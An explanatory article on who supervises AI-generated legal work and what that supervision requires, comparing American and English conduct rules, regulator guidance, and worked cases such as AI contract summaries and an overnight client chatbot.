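# Supervision of AI Output in Legal Practice: Who Oversees It and What Oversight Requires

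## How lawyers supervise delegated work, and where AI now enters it

Supervision of AI output in legal practice means lawyers overseeing the research, drafts, summaries and advice that artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce for client matters. Lawyers have long delegated work to other people and answered for the result, and their regulators wrote the conduct rules with this in mind. Lawyers now give some of that work to large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. In August 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and most law firms in England and Wales, issued a warning notice on the subject. *Misuse of AI* (2026) described AI tools as commonplace in the workplace and reported that senior judges had been referring possible misconduct to the SRA over invented material in court papers.

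Being accountable for work is different from supervising it. A lawyer is accountable for a document when a client, a court or a regulator can hold her responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Supervision is the earlier work of setting the task's limits, monitoring its progress, and reviewing and correcting the result. A regulator can fully specify who is accountable without clearly defining what supervision requires.

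### From paralegal to partner

In a typical firm, the partners own the business and have final responsibility for its clients' matters. Associates are qualified lawyers employed by the firm, and they do much of the research, negotiation and drafting. Trainees are gaining supervised experience before they qualify, and paralegals do legal tasks without a lawyer's licence. English firms also employ legal executives, who have a separate professional qualification. Firms delegate other work to outside investigators, companies that build document databases for large lawsuits, and lawyers in other countries.

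Work usually moves up through a firm. A paralegal assembles the papers, a trainee writes a research note, an associate turns the note into a letter of advice, and a partner approves the letter. Firms largely decide for themselves who must approve what. The SRA's *Effective supervision*, guidance that the regulator rewrote after a Court of Appeal ruling in March 2026, describes some of their practices. Under one protocol, a partner or senior solicitor checks every communication with a client and must approve every court document before it is filed. Other firms list the items that a junior must always discuss in draft, such as novel advice, key documents and messages to clients about costs.

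How much else a supervisor reads depends on risk. The SRA says she may need some awareness of every file when the work is high-risk. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample can be enough, provided it includes work the junior did not ask her to look at. A trainee needs a larger share of their work checked than someone with a long record of doing similar work well.

A licensed solicitor remains responsible for work delegated to an unlicensed colleague, even one with more experience. In one of the SRA's illustrations, a solicitor three years past qualification supervises an unlicensed colleague with 20 years' experience and is still responsible for the colleague's tasks. In another, a single solicitor supervises three legal executives, who manage five paralegals between them. The solicitor stays responsible for the litigation even though the legal executives review the daily work. The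 SRA accepts long chains like this if the controls are genuine. It would not accept a solicitor with a full caseload looking at the work of ten paralegals only every few months, an example that Legal Futures highlighted in *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*.

### The American duties

Each American state sets its own conduct rules for lawyers. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national professional body, publishes Model Rules that are not binding until a state adopts them. According to the ABA Journal's *The Fundamentals*, every state bases its rules on them, though California uses a different format.

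Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably needs. In 2012 the ABA amended an official comment to the rule, so that keeping up with the law now includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Forty states, D.C. and Puerto Rico have adopted this duty, according to LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*. The duty concerns what the lawyer herself knows. She could satisfy it by understanding that chatbots invent cases, but the comment doesn't specify how much of a chatbot's memo she has to check.

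Rule 5.1 sets separate duties for lawyers who manage a firm and lawyers who directly supervise a colleague. Under the version Kansas adopted, the Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers*, partners and other managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that all its lawyers follow the conduct rules. A lawyer with direct authority over another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that this colleague follows them. Under the official comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*, partners may not assume that everyone in the firm will inevitably conform. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 5.1 Responsibilities of Lawyers Who Have Ownership Interests* tells managing partners that they do not have to guarantee an associate's compliance but must create reasonable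 safeguards. It also advises supervisors to review all of a supervised lawyer's written work for a while and to test whether the policies they believe the firm has are in use.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* (2022) applies the same two levels of supervision to everyone who is not a lawyer. Managers must make sure the firm has measures in place, and the direct supervisor must oversee the individual. If an assistant does something that would have broken the rules had a lawyer done it, a lawyer is personally responsible if she ordered the conduct or approved it knowing what it was. A partner or direct supervisor is also responsible if she learned of the conduct while there was still time to avoid or limit the damage and failed to act. A lawyer who knew nothing is not automatically responsible for the assistant's act, but she still has to show that she made reasonable efforts to supervise.

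According to the comments on the Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*, lawyers must instruct and supervise their assistants, should be responsible for their work product, and should take into account that assistants have no legal training and face no professional discipline. How much a lawyer must do when using outside providers depends on the provider's education, experience and reputation, the type of service, and the terms that protect client information.

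Rule 5.3 is written for supervising people. It covers a "nonlawyer" whom the lawyer employs, retains or associates with, and the lawyer's duty concerns "the person's conduct". But the comment on outside help lists an internet-based storage service alongside investigators and scanning firms, so the rule already covers technology, at least when a company supplies it. The ABA addressed generative AI directly in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). A language model has no education or professional record to weigh, however, so lawyers need other factors to consider when supervising its work.

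### The duties in England and Wales

Under English law, only an authorised or exempt person may carry on the six "reserved legal activities" named in the Legal Services Act 2007, including conducting litigation, appearing in court, and certain conveyancing and probate work. Anyone may do most other legal work, including giving general advice and drafting ordinary contracts.

In *Mazur*, the March 2026 ruling on the conduct of litigation, the Court of Appeal held that people without a licence may lawfully perform any task within it on behalf of an authorised person, who remains responsible. The SRA takes this to mean that the solicitor must exercise proper direction, management, supervision and control. Sometimes the solicitor must approve each step beforehand, but routine tasks need less supervision.

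The general supervision duties apply to both reserved and unreserved work. Individual solicitors must follow the SRA's Code of Conduct for Solicitors, and firms must follow its Code of Conduct for Firms. The SRA's Authorisation of Firms Rules set the terms on which a firm may practise.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Code for Solicitors, 3.5 | A solicitor who supervises or manages others providing legal services | Remain accountable for the work done through them, and supervise client work effectively |
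| Code for Solicitors, 3.6 | A solicitor who manages individuals | Ensure that they are competent and keep their knowledge and skills up to date |
| Code for Firms, 2.1 | The firm | Have effective governance, systems and controls that ensure compliance |
| Code for Firms, 4.3 | The firm | Ensure that managers and employees are competent and stay so |
| Code for Firms, 4.4 | The firm | Have an effective system for supervising clients' matters |
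| Code for Firms, 9.1 | The compliance officer for legal practice | Take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm and its people comply |
| Authorisation Rules, 9.4 | The firm | Have, or hire in, a lawyer with at least three years in practice who supervises the firm's work |

Accountability under paragraph 3.5 is stricter than under its American counterpart because it does not depend on what the supervisor knew or ordered. The duty to supervise "effectively" is less specific, and the SRA explains it through guidance and examples. In one fictional example, six paralegals at a conveyancing firm used a template to advise clients on new leases. The developer changed its standard terms, but nobody updated the template. The supervising partner had not taught the paralegals how to use it, did not sample their letters and did not follow up the early complaints, so the mistake continued for more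 than five years. The firm in the example pays a £15,000 fine. The SRA may also act on a serious failure of supervision even if no client was harmed.

Firms must also keep records that demonstrate compliance, and solicitors must be able to justify their decisions. The SRA expects them to write down their reasons when they design a scheme of delegation.

As in America, several of the duties concern people. Paragraph 3.5 refers to "others" and 3.6 to "individuals", and the SRA points out in its warning notice that AI has no separate legal personality. Paragraph 4.4, however, concerns the client's matter rather than the worker. On a plain reading, a firm's system for supervising matters is not effective if it ignores the part that software played. The SRA's 2026 guidance supports this reading. In two short paragraphs, the SRA asks firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-generated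 work looks like in practice.

### What AI does in firms

AI output can enter the chain of supervision at any level, because trainees, associates and partners can all open the same tool, whereas a junior's draft enters near the bottom. *Generative AI*, a guide from the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, lists the main uses as analysing contracts, drafting and summarising documents, searching the large document sets that parties exchange in litigation, running client chatbots and searching a firm's own know-how. Products made for lawyers include Harvey, a platform for daily legal tasks across practice areas; CoCounsel, from the publisher Thomson Reuters; and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, which answers research questions in conversation and links to the authorities it cites. Lawyers also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot.

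These uses differ in how easily a supervisor can check the output. A research answer names its authorities, so a supervisor can look them up. A summary of 300 pages is harder to check properly, because the supervisor has to go back to the 300 pages. Contract-review software compares a client's agreement with market norms and flags the departures, but the flags don't show what the software missed. Client-facing chatbots sort enquiries by urgency and answer common legal questions at any hour, so the client may well read an answer before any lawyer does. The SRA warned in its *Risk Outlook report* (2023) that a firm remains responsible for errors in a chatbot's initial advice even when another company supplies the chatbot.

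AI agents go further by carrying out a series of steps, including actions in other systems, with little instruction in between. The Law Society cites an April 2026 report that found no evidence of such systems being used in legal practice. This does not establish that nobody uses them, and such findings go out of date quickly.

Good data on AI adoption are scarce. In its August 2026 notice, the SRA describes growing day-to-day use but gives no percentage. Its 2023 report gave figures that were "reportedly" true at the end of 2022: three quarters of the largest solicitors' firms were using AI, nearly twice as many as three years earlier, and over 60% of large firms and a third of small ones were at least exploring generative systems. Those figures are out of date, since ChatGPT was then about a month old, and the three-quarters figure covers every kind of AI, not just the text generators that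 cause most of today's problems. The Law Society also cites a LexisNexis survey of more than 1,000 UK lawyers and legal professionals, 95% of whom expected generative AI to have a noticeable effect on the law, but this figure measures expectations, not use. Surveys of firms can also miss a good deal of use because, as the SRA noted in 2023, staff may casually use online tools in firms that have never adopted AI.

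### Errors that read well

The best-known error is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case or passage that does not exist, which a reviewer can catch by looking it up. A real case cited for something it did not decide is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to read the judgment. The Law Society describes an example from April 2026, *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, in which two solicitors relied on cases that did not support their submissions or dealt with another subject. Omissions are harder still to catch. If a summary of a lease leaves out the break clause, nothing in the summary is false, and only someone who knows the lease will notice the omission. A tool may also state a repealed provision as current law if it does not search a current source, because its model learned from text that ends at some date.

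Fluent wording hides all four because a language model produces the text that is likely to follow what came before. Legal citations are easy to imitate because they have a rigid form (two names, a year, an abbreviation for the court, and a number). The SRA suggested in 2023 that systems had learned that legal arguments contain references in such formats, but not that the references had to be genuine. The model generates real and invented citations in the same way, so they look alike. Connecting the tool to a controlled legal database helps, though the SRA still expects firms to check the output.

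The quality of a human junior's writing is a rough guide to the quality of their thinking. A trainee who has not understood a case tends to write a thin paragraph about it or ask for help. Supervisors learn to notice these signs and check weak passages more closely. An AI model, however, writes fluently whether or not it has the law right. The judge in *Rodney* did notice inconsistent references to cases, unusual sign-offs and phrases typical of generated text. Such traces reveal careless use of AI, but they do not show which proposition of law is wrong. The SRA also observed in 2023 that the high output of an AI system makes it harder to supervise, and that one system's error can affect far more people than one person's.

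So in both countries a licensed person is responsible for the letter, contract or court filing, however it was written. Do these rules also specify who must oversee the AI, and how?

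## What supervising an AI system would have to include

Whether the rules specify who must oversee an AI system depends on what counts as overseeing it. A firm can "supervise", "check" or "take responsibility" without doing the other two, though lawyers writing about AI often use these terms interchangeably.

### Accountability, verification and supervision

Accountability is the duty to answer for a piece of work, and it exists even if no one takes any action. Verification means checking a particular output against sources or facts before relying on it, one document at a time. Supervision is the direction and oversight of delegated work across many documents, for as long as the work continues.

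If a partner signs a letter of advice that an associate drafted with a chatbot, the partner is fully accountable for it, even if nobody verified the letter or supervised the work. Accountability without supervision may have been common before AI. VinciWorks' *New SRA guidance on effective supervision* reports that the SRA once reviewed 76 files and found evidence of supervision in only 29, though solicitors were accountable for all 76. Some supervisors may have talked through the work on the other 47 and written nothing down. Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, compares a lawyer who signs without real control to a fuse, which does not direct the current but takes the damage when the system fails.

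Verification can also happen without the other parts of supervision. A lawyer who looks up every case in an AI memo and deletes two that don't exist has verified the memo. But if she tells nobody, a colleague using the same tool that afternoon won't find out about the fake cases, and the firm may not even know that they have the tool. Checking the work also doesn't make someone accountable for it. A law librarian may look up the citations for a court filing, but the solicitor answers to the court for them.

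A supervisor who reads one in ten of a team's letters supervises all of the work but verifies only a tenth of it. A supervisor also need not be the person accountable for the work. In the SRA's example of legal executives managing paralegals, the executives oversee the daily work, but the solicitor remains responsible for it.

Datoo argues that lawyers who put AI research before a court must verify it as well as supervise it. He is right about court filings, because a firm with a good supervision system can still cite a false case. But a firm could also verify every filing and still not know how its staff use AI in other work. The SRA seems to separate the two in practice. The Law Gazette reported that the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and that the issues under investigation include supervision as well as inaccurate citations. The reports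 are not findings of misconduct.

### Six questions from the supervision of people

Lawyers can work out what supervising AI involves from their existing duties in supervising people. One of the SRA's fictional cases shows most of the ways supervision can fail. A consumer claims firm gave 12 paralegals a process map and left them to work on their own. They sent large numbers of identical letters to potential defendants, ignoring information the firm already had. Their supervisor worked three days a week, had other duties, and had a background in criminal litigation. He could see the list of files but discussed casework only when a paralegal asked him a question.

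The firm in the example pays a £30,000 fine. It also hires three more experienced lawyers to supervise full-time, teaches the paralegals when to escalate a problem, holds regular catch-ups, and has the supervisors review a random selection of each paralegal's live files every month. These changes address five questions: who supervises, how competent they must be, what instructions apply, how work is monitored and problems are escalated, and how much work is reviewed.

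A sixth question, drawn from other duties, is whether there is a record of the supervision and whether the supervisor can stop the work. The SRA expects firms to be able to show evidence of supervision, such as emails, file notes and time records, though they need not record every informal conversation. It also expects firms to act promptly when an audit finds a problem. The American duty under Rule 5.3 to limit the damage from an assistant's misconduct also requires the authority to step in.

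| Question | A complete answer for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Who supervises? | A named lawyer for the matter and a named person for the tool across the firm, each with time for the job |
| With what competence? | Enough knowledge of the area of law to recognise a wrong answer, and knowledge of the tool's usual errors |
| Under what instructions? | Written limits on tasks, client data and sources, with technical blocks where the system could exceed them |
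| With what monitoring and escalation? | Someone tracks errors, complaints and changes to the tool, and set triggers send unusual or urgent work to a lawyer |
| With how much review? | A stated share of outputs, some chosen at random, which a reviewer compares with the source documents at stated stages |
| With what record and power to stop the work? | A log of the tool, user, prompts, outputs, edits and checks, and a named person who can withdraw the tool and recall its work |

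Writing these answers down is not enough. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) highlighted the same point about supervision structures in the SRA's revised guidance of 12 June. A firm that promises to review a tenth of its AI summaries, for example, has to know whether anyone reviewed them.

Some requirements for supervising people carry over to AI more easily than others, and what competence requires is already in dispute. In 2019 the ABA resolved that lawyers must have a basic understanding of how AI tools produce results. In *Synthetic Thought*, a student note in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, Lawrence (2025) objects that even experts find this hard to explain, and would rather have lawyers learn when to use the tools and when to avoid them. Datoo says that nobody can meaningfully oversee a system they don't understand. Lawrence and Datoo disagree less than it seems, because much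 of what Datoo wants lawyers to understand is where systems fail and how to question their outputs. A supervisor can know both without the mathematics, just as a partner can supervise a trainee without knowing how the brain works.

Instructions need more adapting. The SRA tells people under supervision not to work outside what the supervisor has delegated to them, and a paralegal can understand that and comply. Telling a language model to use only the attached documents makes it more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. Some limits therefore have to be technical, such as denying the system access to the firm's email, and others have to be rules for the human user. In *AI, lawyers and law firms*, Bana and Mandou-Berranger suggest that firms list approved platforms, give precise guidance on prompts and specify which documents lawyers may upload.

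Escalation is the hardest part of supervision to transfer to an AI system, because it ordinarily relies partly on the junior to raise problems. The SRA expects solicitors to say when a task is beyond them, and it tells supervisees to raise issues well before a deadline. A language model's fluent answers give little such warning, so the firm has to decide which signs should trigger escalation. These might include a lease above a certain value, an answer with no source, or a client who mentions a court date.

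Records may be easier to keep for AI than for people, since software can save every prompt and answer automatically, while conversations between colleagues usually go unrecorded. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* predicts that clients suing for negligence will ask for the tool's identity and configuration, who used it and for what task, the prompts, outputs and edits, and the steps taken to check the work. An automatic log supplies most of this information, but it won't show that anyone checked the work unless the checker adds an entry.

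### Four cases

A sole practitioner with no staff asks a research tool whether a landlord can recover a particular cost. The answer cites four cases, and she reads all of them. She is accountable for the advice and has verified the research, but nobody supervises her. The SRA exempts freelancers and sole practitioners without staff from arranging a supervisor. She can still go through the six questions. The answer to "who" is always herself, and most of the other answers describe competent use of the tool, such as choosing a suitable one, protecting client information and reading the sources. Thinking of this as supervision adds one useful habit, which is watching over several months for errors the tool repeats, such as wrong limitation periods.

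In the second case, an associate has a chatbot draft a legal argument, tidies it up and sends it to a partner, who signs it believing that the associate wrote it. The partner is accountable, and the SRA adds in its warning notice that supervisors may have breached their own duties if false citations reach a court without adequate review or supervision. The partner is supervising the associate, at least in form, but nobody is supervising the use of AI, because only the associate knows about it.

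The secrecy also undermines the partner's judgement about how much to check. She checks this associate's work lightly because their own research earned it, and she is now unknowingly checking a chatbot's research just as lightly. A rule that associates must say when and how they used AI would let her choose the right amount of review. An associate could still break the rule, so she also needs to look up some citations in work that appears to be entirely human.

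Suppose a company is buying another and its lawyers run 4,000 of the target's contracts through a tool that summarises each one. The lawyers remain accountable, and Solicitors Journal points out that a red flag missed in such a review could lead to a negligence claim or a dispute over the seller's warranties. But they cannot check every summary without reading every contract, which is the work the tool was meant to avoid. Instead, they have to supervise the tool by testing it on contracts they already know, deciding which types a lawyer must read in full, sampling the rest, and redoing the work if the sample shows a pattern of mistakes.

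A large workload doesn't justify checking only a small sample. In another SRA example, a firm has junior staff do a large volume of high-risk work and checks only a little of it, arguing that nobody could realistically see every file. The SRA would not accept this and would expect the firm to pay for enough supervision to match its business model. The same reasoning should apply to contract summaries when one overlooked clause could make the purchase fail. A small sample might be enough if the tool is only sorting expired supply agreements into folders.

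In the fourth case, a firm's website assistant tells a tenant at two in the morning how long she has to respond to an eviction notice. No lawyer sees the answer before she relies on it. Holding every answer until a lawyer had verified it would end the overnight service, so the firm's lawyers have to supervise before and after the conversation. Beforehand they limit the questions the system may answer, and in the morning they read the transcripts and contact anyone who received a wrong answer. They also need a way to handle urgent enquiries during the night. The SRA already says that staff who work different hours from their supervisor should have live support available, and a tenant with a deadline that day needs it at least as much.

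Fishman Haygood's *Ethical Rules for Using Generative AI in Your Practice* leaves open whether an American lawyer who hosts or supervises an AI service is in effect giving the advice herself, possibly to people in states where she has no licence. If she is, she would need to know where the tenant lives before the system answers.

### Tool, assistant or service provider

Some lawyers would treat AI like a calculator, which they learn to use but don't supervise. If they press the wrong key, the mistake is theirs. On this view, the duty of competence already requires lawyers to learn what a tool does and check its results, and "supervising" software is only a figure of speech. The question is older than ChatGPT. *The Model Rules of Autonomous Conduct* (Walters, 2019) had already examined the duties of lawyers who use AI tools under the Model Rules.

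Lawrence argues for the tool view by comparing AI to an encyclopedia, which assists but needs no supervision because it does not act autonomously. He accepts that Rule 5.3 probably extends to software. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's wording from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", without having AI in mind, and in 2019 it took the position that the rule covers AI. But he doubts that supervising AI is practical, because a lawyer cannot guide the reasoning of a system whose workings she cannot see. She ends up letting it work alone and checking the result, which he likens to fact-checking a roll of the dice. He mainly advises lawyers to check every output and to use an ordinary search when checking isn't worth the trouble, both of which a competent user would do anyway.

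Other writers also find the existing rules adequate. In *The Legal Ethics of Generative AI*, Perlman (2024) considers the Model Rules a useful guide for the technology and finds the confidentiality problems it raises much like those lawyers have long faced with cloud services. Bana and Mandou-Berranger suggest that using AI could be comparable to using a legal database, which lawyers need not mention to clients. Their comparison is about disclosure, though, and a lawyer who need not tell a client about a tool could still have a duty to oversee it.

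People who compare AI to an assistant mostly mean it as an analogy. New Law Journal's *Bias in AI* reported that Paul Philip, then the SRA's chief executive, likened overseeing the use of AI to supervising a junior employee. Gantt and Campanelli (2025) tell lawyers to consider the same ethical duties "as if" they were overseeing another nonlawyer. A Solicitors Journal article compares giving research to AI with giving it to an unqualified assistant, but also calls AI a workflow tool. Swisher, in *The Right to (Human) Counsel*, imagines AI lawyers that might one day meet the profession's ethical standards. Until they can, he would keep AI as a tool for a human lawyer "to review and supervise", so he evidently sees no contradiction in supervising a tool.

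A third possibility is to treat the company behind the system as an outside service provider. *Law-Related Artificial Intelligence* (Spahn, 2023) applies the duties of outsourcing: investigating how the vendor protects confidential information, checking for conflicts of interest, supervising the vendor and working out how to bill the client. Unlike the software, the vendor has a contract and a reputation. But the product of a vendor that passes all these checks can still misread a break clause.

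The English rules on outsourcing fit AI badly for another reason. The SRA says that a firm that outsources work entirely, for example to a lawyer in another country, is not responsible for supervising it in the ordinary sense, though the firm's contract with its client may require some care. A solicitor who prompts a tool and pastes the result into her own letter can hardly claim that exception, because nobody at the software company has agreed to advise her client.

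The best reply to the calculator argument is that lawyers ask AI to do work that requires judgement. Summarising a 90-page lease means deciding which clauses matter enough to include, a judgement a firm would once have paid a trainee to make. A legal database may miss a case, but the lawyer still reads the ones it finds and decides what they mean, whereas an AI summary can replace that reading.

AI errors are also harder to predict than a calculator's, which the user can nearly always avoid by pressing the right keys. The SRA defines AI partly by its ability to produce outputs that nobody has "explicitly determined or programmed in advance", so a lawyer can write a careful prompt and still get a wrong answer. Someone therefore has to keep checking the output even when the user is skilled, and lawyers supervise trainees for much the same reason.

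A defender of the tool view can answer that a competent lawyer checks unpredictable results. This answer works whenever one person requests the output, can check all of it, and does so before anyone relies on it. It explains the sole practitioner's case better than any theory of supervision does. It also explains much of the secret chatbot draft, where the associate misused a tool and the partner's duty was to supervise the associate. Even there, competence rules are not enough, because the partner's responsibility comes from the rules on supervising people. The defender's answer adds why the partner's usual trust in the associate was misplaced.

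The tool view fits the 4,000 contracts and the overnight assistant poorly. If competence means checking every output before anyone relies on it, both uses are improper however well the firm runs them. Its defenders could say that competence includes testing, sampling and monitoring, but then they have accepted nearly everything in the table and are only calling it competence instead of supervision. The label matters because a duty of competent use falls on the lawyer who uses the tool, whereas supervision duties also reach partners and firms that never used it. No lawyer is using the website assistant overnight. Consistent with this, Joseph, Hollander & Craft (2023), writing about client intake, saw little doubt that an AI program serving clients counts as a nonlawyer assistant.

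AI agents fit the view of AI as a tool even less well. Bana and Mandou-Berranger argue that individual lawyers cannot supervise work that an agent takes over from office administrators, and that firms will have to rely on audits and risk thresholds for the whole system. Datoo describes an agent that chooses the next step in a lawsuit, writes the pleading and triggers the filing, with only nominal review by a solicitor. In England and Wales, this could raise a question of licensing as well as quality, because *Mazur* allows delegation only if an authorised person keeps real direction and control. Calling the agent a tool would not show that the solicitor conducted the litigation.

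The same product can need very different oversight depending on its use. As long as a sole practitioner reads every case her research tool cites, her own competence is nearly enough. If she has it sort a client's 4,000 leases, or runs it on her website overnight, she will need to limit what it can do, monitor it, check samples of its output and have a way to switch it off.

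## What professional guidance says about overseeing AI output, and what it leaves open

Regulators and bar associations have published a good deal about AI since 2023. They agree that lawyers are responsible for the work, and they insist that lawyers check citations before submitting them to a court. They say less about how much of the output a lawyer must check when she uses a tool to summarise, for example, a client's 4,000 leases, and some of what they say is inconsistent.

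The documents also differ in legal weight. A formal ABA opinion interprets the Model Rules but binds nobody by itself. The SRA's supervision guidance sets no new standards, but the SRA takes it into account when enforcing existing ones. In its August 2026 warning notice, the SRA warns solicitors that they risk disciplinary action if they fail to have proper regard to the notice. Court rules and statutes do bind lawyers, but the recent American ones on AI mostly concern court papers.

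### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, in July 2024. Katten's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* lists the opinion's topics as competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, candour to courts, supervision and fees.

The supervision part is mainly about people who use AI. Managing lawyers must adopt clear policies on which uses the firm permits. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff meet their professional duties when using AI, and must see that they are trained in what the tools can and cannot do. For example, if a paralegal pastes a chatbot's research into a memo, these duties concern supervising the paralegal.

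The committee says the concepts in older ABA opinions on outsourcing "also apply to GAI [generative AI] providers and tools". Those opinions, including Formal Opinion 08-451 from 2008, tell lawyers to check a provider's references and credentials, security policies, hiring practices and system for detecting conflicts of interest, and to obtain a confidentiality agreement.

The "concepts" in the opinion's supervision section are the checks on outside providers, which the committee extends to software without calling the software a nonlawyer. Several of the checks, such as the one on hiring practices, make sense only for the company that sells the tool. Lawyers sometimes cite the opinion as classing AI itself as a nonlawyer assistant under Rule 5.3. The ABA had taken the position in 2019 that Rule 5.3 covers AI, so that broader claim has some support elsewhere, but the supervision section does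 not establish it.

The difference matters in practice because a firm can finish most checks on a provider before buying, whereas a supervisor of a nonlawyer assistant must keep giving instructions and reviewing work for as long as the assistant works there. On the narrower reading, a lawyer's continuing duty to monitor the tool's output comes mainly from the rule on competence, which applies more to the lawyer using the tool than to the partner supervising her.

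The Florida Bar had come closer to the assistant view six months earlier. In Opinion 24-1, it acknowledged that Florida's version of Rule 5.3 defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person, but found many of the standards for assistants useful for AI. Although this was still an analogy, it came with a fairly definite instruction that lawyers should review AI work in the situations where they would review a paralegal's.

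Under Opinion 512, how much checking competence requires depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives an example close to the problem of the 4,000 leases, in which a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller subset by reading those contracts herself, and found the summaries accurate, she does not necessarily have to read the whole set. The committee adds that a tool built for legal work may need less checking, especially if the lawyer's past experience with it gives her good reason to trust the results.

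However, in the part on candour to courts, the committee says that competence requires lawyers to review all generative AI outputs for accuracy and correct the errors. It presents this as a point it has already discussed, but the earlier discussion allowed a lawyer to leave some outputs unread. A lawyer who uses generative AI to summarise 4,000 leases cannot follow both passages literally.

One way to reconcile them is to apply the stricter passage only to material for a court, the subject of the part where it appears. She would then have a workable rule, which is to check everything in a filing and base other checks on risk. The committee probably meant this. But the wording is not limited to filings, and a cautious lawyer, or an opposing lawyer in a negligence claim, could quote it against anyone who relied on a test.

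The contract example also lacks details a lawyer would need to apply it. The committee doesn't specify how many contracts she should test, whether she should choose them at random, or how similar they must be to the rest. Nor does it say how accurate the summaries must be, or whether she must repeat the test when the vendor changes the model. Suppose she tests 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no mistakes. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, or about 230 faulty summaries out of 4,000. That might be tolerable for sorting old files, but it would be a poor basis for telling a buyer that none of the leases has an unusual break clause.

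Two years after the opinion, the Model Rules still had no framework for AI. A New York City Bar Association committee asked for one in a policy paper, according to *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* (Keckley, 2026). Most of the newer American material comes from the states.

### The English guidance

In the supervision guidance it rewrote in 2026, the SRA says that those who use AI tools "should consider" what it means in practice to supervise the resulting work effectively. This includes "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" of whatever the tools help to produce. An authorised person must also remain ultimately responsible for every legal service in which AI played a part. For more information, the SRA refers AI users to a webpage run by SRA Innovate, its service for firms with questions about new technology.

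The SRA's wording is firmest on accountability. Firms "must" have an authorised individual who is ultimately responsible, but they "should consider" what supervision involves. The SRA requires only that the review be human, so a paralegal could apparently check an AI draft as long as a solicitor remained responsible for it. The passage has no test for whether a particular paralegal would notice a wrong statement of law.

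What the guidance requires depends mostly on the meaning of "appropriate". For supervising people, the SRA lists factors for deciding how much work to check. A firm could sensibly apply two of these to AI output, the risk to the client and the amount of judgement in the task. The supervisee's experience and competence would be harder to apply, because a tool may have summarised a million documents without anyone having recorded how many summaries were right.

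The current text of the guidance doesn't cover firms that use AI to help with supervision, for instance by picking out files for a supervisor to look at, although some press reports said that the guidance does. It suggests that firms extract management information from their case management systems to understand caseloads, but this need not involve AI. A firm that wants software to choose which of a trainee's files a partner reads therefore has only the general duties to guide it. It would have to ask whether the partner still sees work that neither the trainee nor the software has selected.

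The SRA's August notice is more specific about court papers. Solicitors should be assured that every authority they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and advances their argument. This covers real cases cited for the wrong proposition as well as invented cases. The SRA supports this with a series of recent rulings on false authorities, and says that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence.

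Under the notice, staff should also enter client information into a tool only where the firm has suitable contractual, technical and organisational safeguards, and firms cannot assume that a paid product provides them. The notice separately warns solicitors employed by businesses that their employer may have built an AI tool for its own field that is not designed for legal work. The employer's interest in promoting the tool might also conflict with the solicitor's professional duties.

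The SRA adds nothing specific to AI on sampling, tracking errors or withdrawing a faulty tool. It explains that the notice focuses on risks that have come to its attention, which were inaccurate information and breaches of confidentiality. Judges and opponents look up citations, so false ones tend to come to light. But a summary that omits a break clause may sit in a file for years before the client discovers the problem, and even then nobody may trace it to the software. Guidance written in response to reported incidents will therefore tend to focus on errors that outsiders can easily find.

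In May 2026 the Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates barristers, issued guidance on AI and other technologies that includes a warning about AI agents. Most barristers are self-employed, and many have no partner above them or firm-wide system to report to, so the person who prompts a tool is often the only one available to check its output. Guidance for barristers therefore has to deal mainly with competent use and verification.

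### California's attempt to write rules

In August 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving the principles of the Bar's 2023 AI guidance into the state's Rules of Professional Conduct, and what further guidance was needed on AI agents. The Bar's ethics committee, the Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct (COPRAC), responded with new guidance and rule amendments.

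The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to saying outright that lawyers must supervise the AI itself. In a footnote, COPRAC explains that it uses "supervision" in the ordinary sense unless it is referring to Rules 5.1, 5.2 or 5.3, and notes that the duty of competence "requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". It therefore bases the duty to supervise AI on Rule 1.1, which covers competence, rather than Rule 5.3, which covers nonlawyer assistants. This is a compromise between those who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an assistant. Managers have separate duties to set policies and train the people who use the AI.

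Much of the guidance concerns AI agents. A lawyer must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. She must never let it file documents or communicate with a court autonomously. Agents may also have standing access to a firm's email and client files, so she must limit that access and have someone monitor it. An agent that sends client information outside the firm needs safeguards and human review. The State Bar of California adds that the more a system can do by itself, the more oversight the lawyer must arrange.

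Lawyers must also reassess a system periodically, because updates can change how it behaves, and whenever they give it a new kind of task. This is one of the few places where these bodies address monitoring over time. The guidance doesn't say how often to reassess, so a firm whose vendor updates the model every few weeks would have to decide for itself whether each update calls for a new test.

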